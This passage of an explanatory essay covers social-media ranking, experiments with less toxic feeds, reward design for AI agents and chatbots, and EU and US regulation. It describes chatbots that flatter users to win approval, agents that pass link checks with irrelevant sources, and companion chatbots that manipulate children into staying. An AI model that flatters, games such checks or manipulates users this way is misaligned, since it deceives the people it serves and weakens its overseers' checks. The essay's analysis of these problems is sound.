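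A post with an interest of 0.8, a bridging strength of 0.3 and a divisive strength of 0.9 would therefore score 0.72, and swapping the two strengths would not change the score. This formula alone would promote a divisive post as readily as a bridging one, so its effect depends heavily on the labels and on whether people read the reply from the other side. Communities and individuals could also pay to give their preferences more weight. This would make the platform less dependent on advertising, but it would favour richer communities, and each community would need someone entitled to speak for it.

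### What a calmer feed costs

A company that removes hostility can lose some of its audience. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts from a random group of people on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those people spent less time on the sites and saw fewer advertisements. Their own posts were also less toxic, so the change improved the sites for other users while reducing the companies' income.

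The results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are more mixed. On average, the new rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 on X. Stray and colleagues say they don't know why X differed. In the newsletter piece *Another algorithm is possible*, Stafford guesses that X had become so infuriating that a calmer feed came as a relief. If so, X could have gained users' time by changing its ranking, but the kind of change matters, because Diverse Approval significantly reduced time on X.

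Users with the new rankings also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. Most of this difference came from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because reading news and having one's assumptions contradicted are often unpleasant. The ranking that lowered toxic posts had no clear effect on users' reported experiences. On Bluesky, the "diversified extremity" feed did not noticeably reduce how often people logged in.

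Even a small loss of users' time can stop a company from acting alone, because its rivals may gain that time. In a hypothetical example, a woman spends 60 minutes a day on each of two apps. If one app switches to a calmer feed, she spends six fewer minutes on it. She spends four of those minutes on the other app and sleeps for the other two.

| | Time on first app | Time on second app |
|---|---|---|
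| Neither app changes | 60 | 60 |
| Only the first app changes | 54 | 64 |
| Both apps change | 58 | 58 |

Each company does better by keeping the provocative feed, whatever the other does. A company that changed alone would lose six minutes. Under a rule that applied to both, each would still lose two, so they might oppose the rule even if their staff preferred the calmer feed. Coordination alone therefore wouldn't solve the problem, as it could if both companies gained by changing together. This argument assumes that the loss is real. If Stafford's guess is right, X could have changed its feed without waiting for a rival to do the same.

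### Changing what an agent earns

Developers can change an agent's reward by checking its claims, asking users for their judgement later, or limiting how much engagement counts.

Checks work best when they are hard to pass by accident. X requires new AI writers to show that at least 95 per cent of their notes contain working links. This catches invented web addresses, but an agent could still pass by linking to a real but irrelevant page. X's own agent therefore also compares the post with its sources, which is slower and more expensive. Agents that write advertisements or campaign posts could face the same test, provided it was run by someone with no stake in the outcome.

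Asking users to rate a chatbot's answer later would help when they will find out for themselves whether it was true. A user who was told that a ticket had been booked might rate the chatbot highly that evening, but would rate it badly after finding out at the airport that there was no ticket. In 2025 Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested a version of this idea by simulating the likely consequences of a chatbot's advice before asking for a rating. Chatbots trained on these ratings helped people reach their goals more often than chatbots trained on immediate ratings, and people were more satisfied with them. Because the consequences were simulated, it is still unclear how well the method works when a company has to wait weeks for real ones.

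Delaying the rating doesn't help if the user never finds out that the advice was bad. A man whose chatbot told him he was right to walk out of his sister's wedding may be just as pleased with the advice a year later, because he never hears her side. Users who leave in disgust may also not answer the survey, so the later ratings could come mainly from satisfied users.

A company could also cap the reward for approval. In the earlier wedding example, the flattering reply beat the candid one by 0.72 to 0.68 when approval had a weight of 0.4. If the company counted approval only up to 0.7, the flattering reply's score would fall to 0.64 and the candid one would win. But a candid reply with a few compliments added might lose only 0.02 in quality and reach the cap on approval, for a total of about 0.75, so training would favour it over both of the others. The cap would still be worth having, because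 a little flattery that leaves the advice intact is a much smaller problem than the one the cap solves.

### What the law can reach

Most laws about harmful content deal with individual posts, but the European Union's Digital Services Act also covers the systems that choose which posts people see. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language the main factors in their recommendations and why some matter more than others. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user. Article 34 requires these large platforms to assess the risks their design creates, including risks to elections, children, mental health and freedom of expression. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks, if necessary by changing how they rank posts. Fines can reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

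The duties to explain and to offer a choice are the easiest to enforce, but probably do the least. An explanation can name the ranking factors without giving their weights, and the audit of X's code found that even publishing the code can leave much of the ranking hidden. The feed without profiling helps people who choose it, but the experiment on X found that switching ranking off did not undo the effects of switching it on. The duties to assess and reduce risks could change the loop, though each company is the first to assess its own product.

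In February 2026, the European Commission used these duties against TikTok, announcing a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke the law. It cited infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It suggested that TikTok might have to disable some of these features over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendations. TikTok rejected the finding and can respond before the Commission decides whether the design is illegal.

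American law is less consistent. Section 230, a 1996 law, generally protects platforms from being sued over what their users post, but courts disagree about whether it covers recommendations. In 2024 a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that the app had recommended, because it treated the recommendation as TikTok's own speech. In 2025 another appeals court rejected a similar argument about Facebook's ranking. Plaintiffs have also avoided the issue by suing over features instead of posts. In March 2026 the Los Angeles jury that heard Zuckerberg testify found that Meta and YouTube had designed their apps negligently.

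Treating recommendations as a company's own speech also makes them harder to regulate, because the American constitution protects speech from the government. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform deciding which posts to show is making editorial choices, much as a newspaper does. But it left open whether this applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A company that says its software gives people what they click on may therefore have a weaker free-speech claim than one that says its feed reflects its own opinions. In 2025 a federal appeals court let most of a Californian law stand for the time being, including its restrictions on personalised "addictive feeds" for children without a parent's consent.

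The free-expression objection is strongest when a law tells companies which posts to promote. A government could describe its critics as a risk to "civic discourse", and a company facing a huge fine might bury anything controversial to be safe. Compulsory bridging would be especially dangerous, because people who challenge a widely accepted injustice may have little support on either side at first. The objection is weaker against rules on automatic playback or night-time notifications, which apply to every post alike. But these rules don't change which posts people see, so they can reduce the time people spend on a feed without making it more truthful.

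Laws on companion chatbots have mostly dealt with safety and disclosure. New York's took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide. New York also requires regular reminders that the companion isn't human, and California requires companies to remind children at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards designed to keep people using the chatbot, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill.

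Washington State's legislature went further in 2026 with House Bill 2225, which targets manipulative ways of holding children's attention, such as a chatbot pretending to be lonely or hurt when a child wants to leave. A court could recognise that tactic from a transcript. It would have more trouble with a chatbot that says it has one more thing to tell the user, the tactic that kept people talking longest in the farewell experiment.
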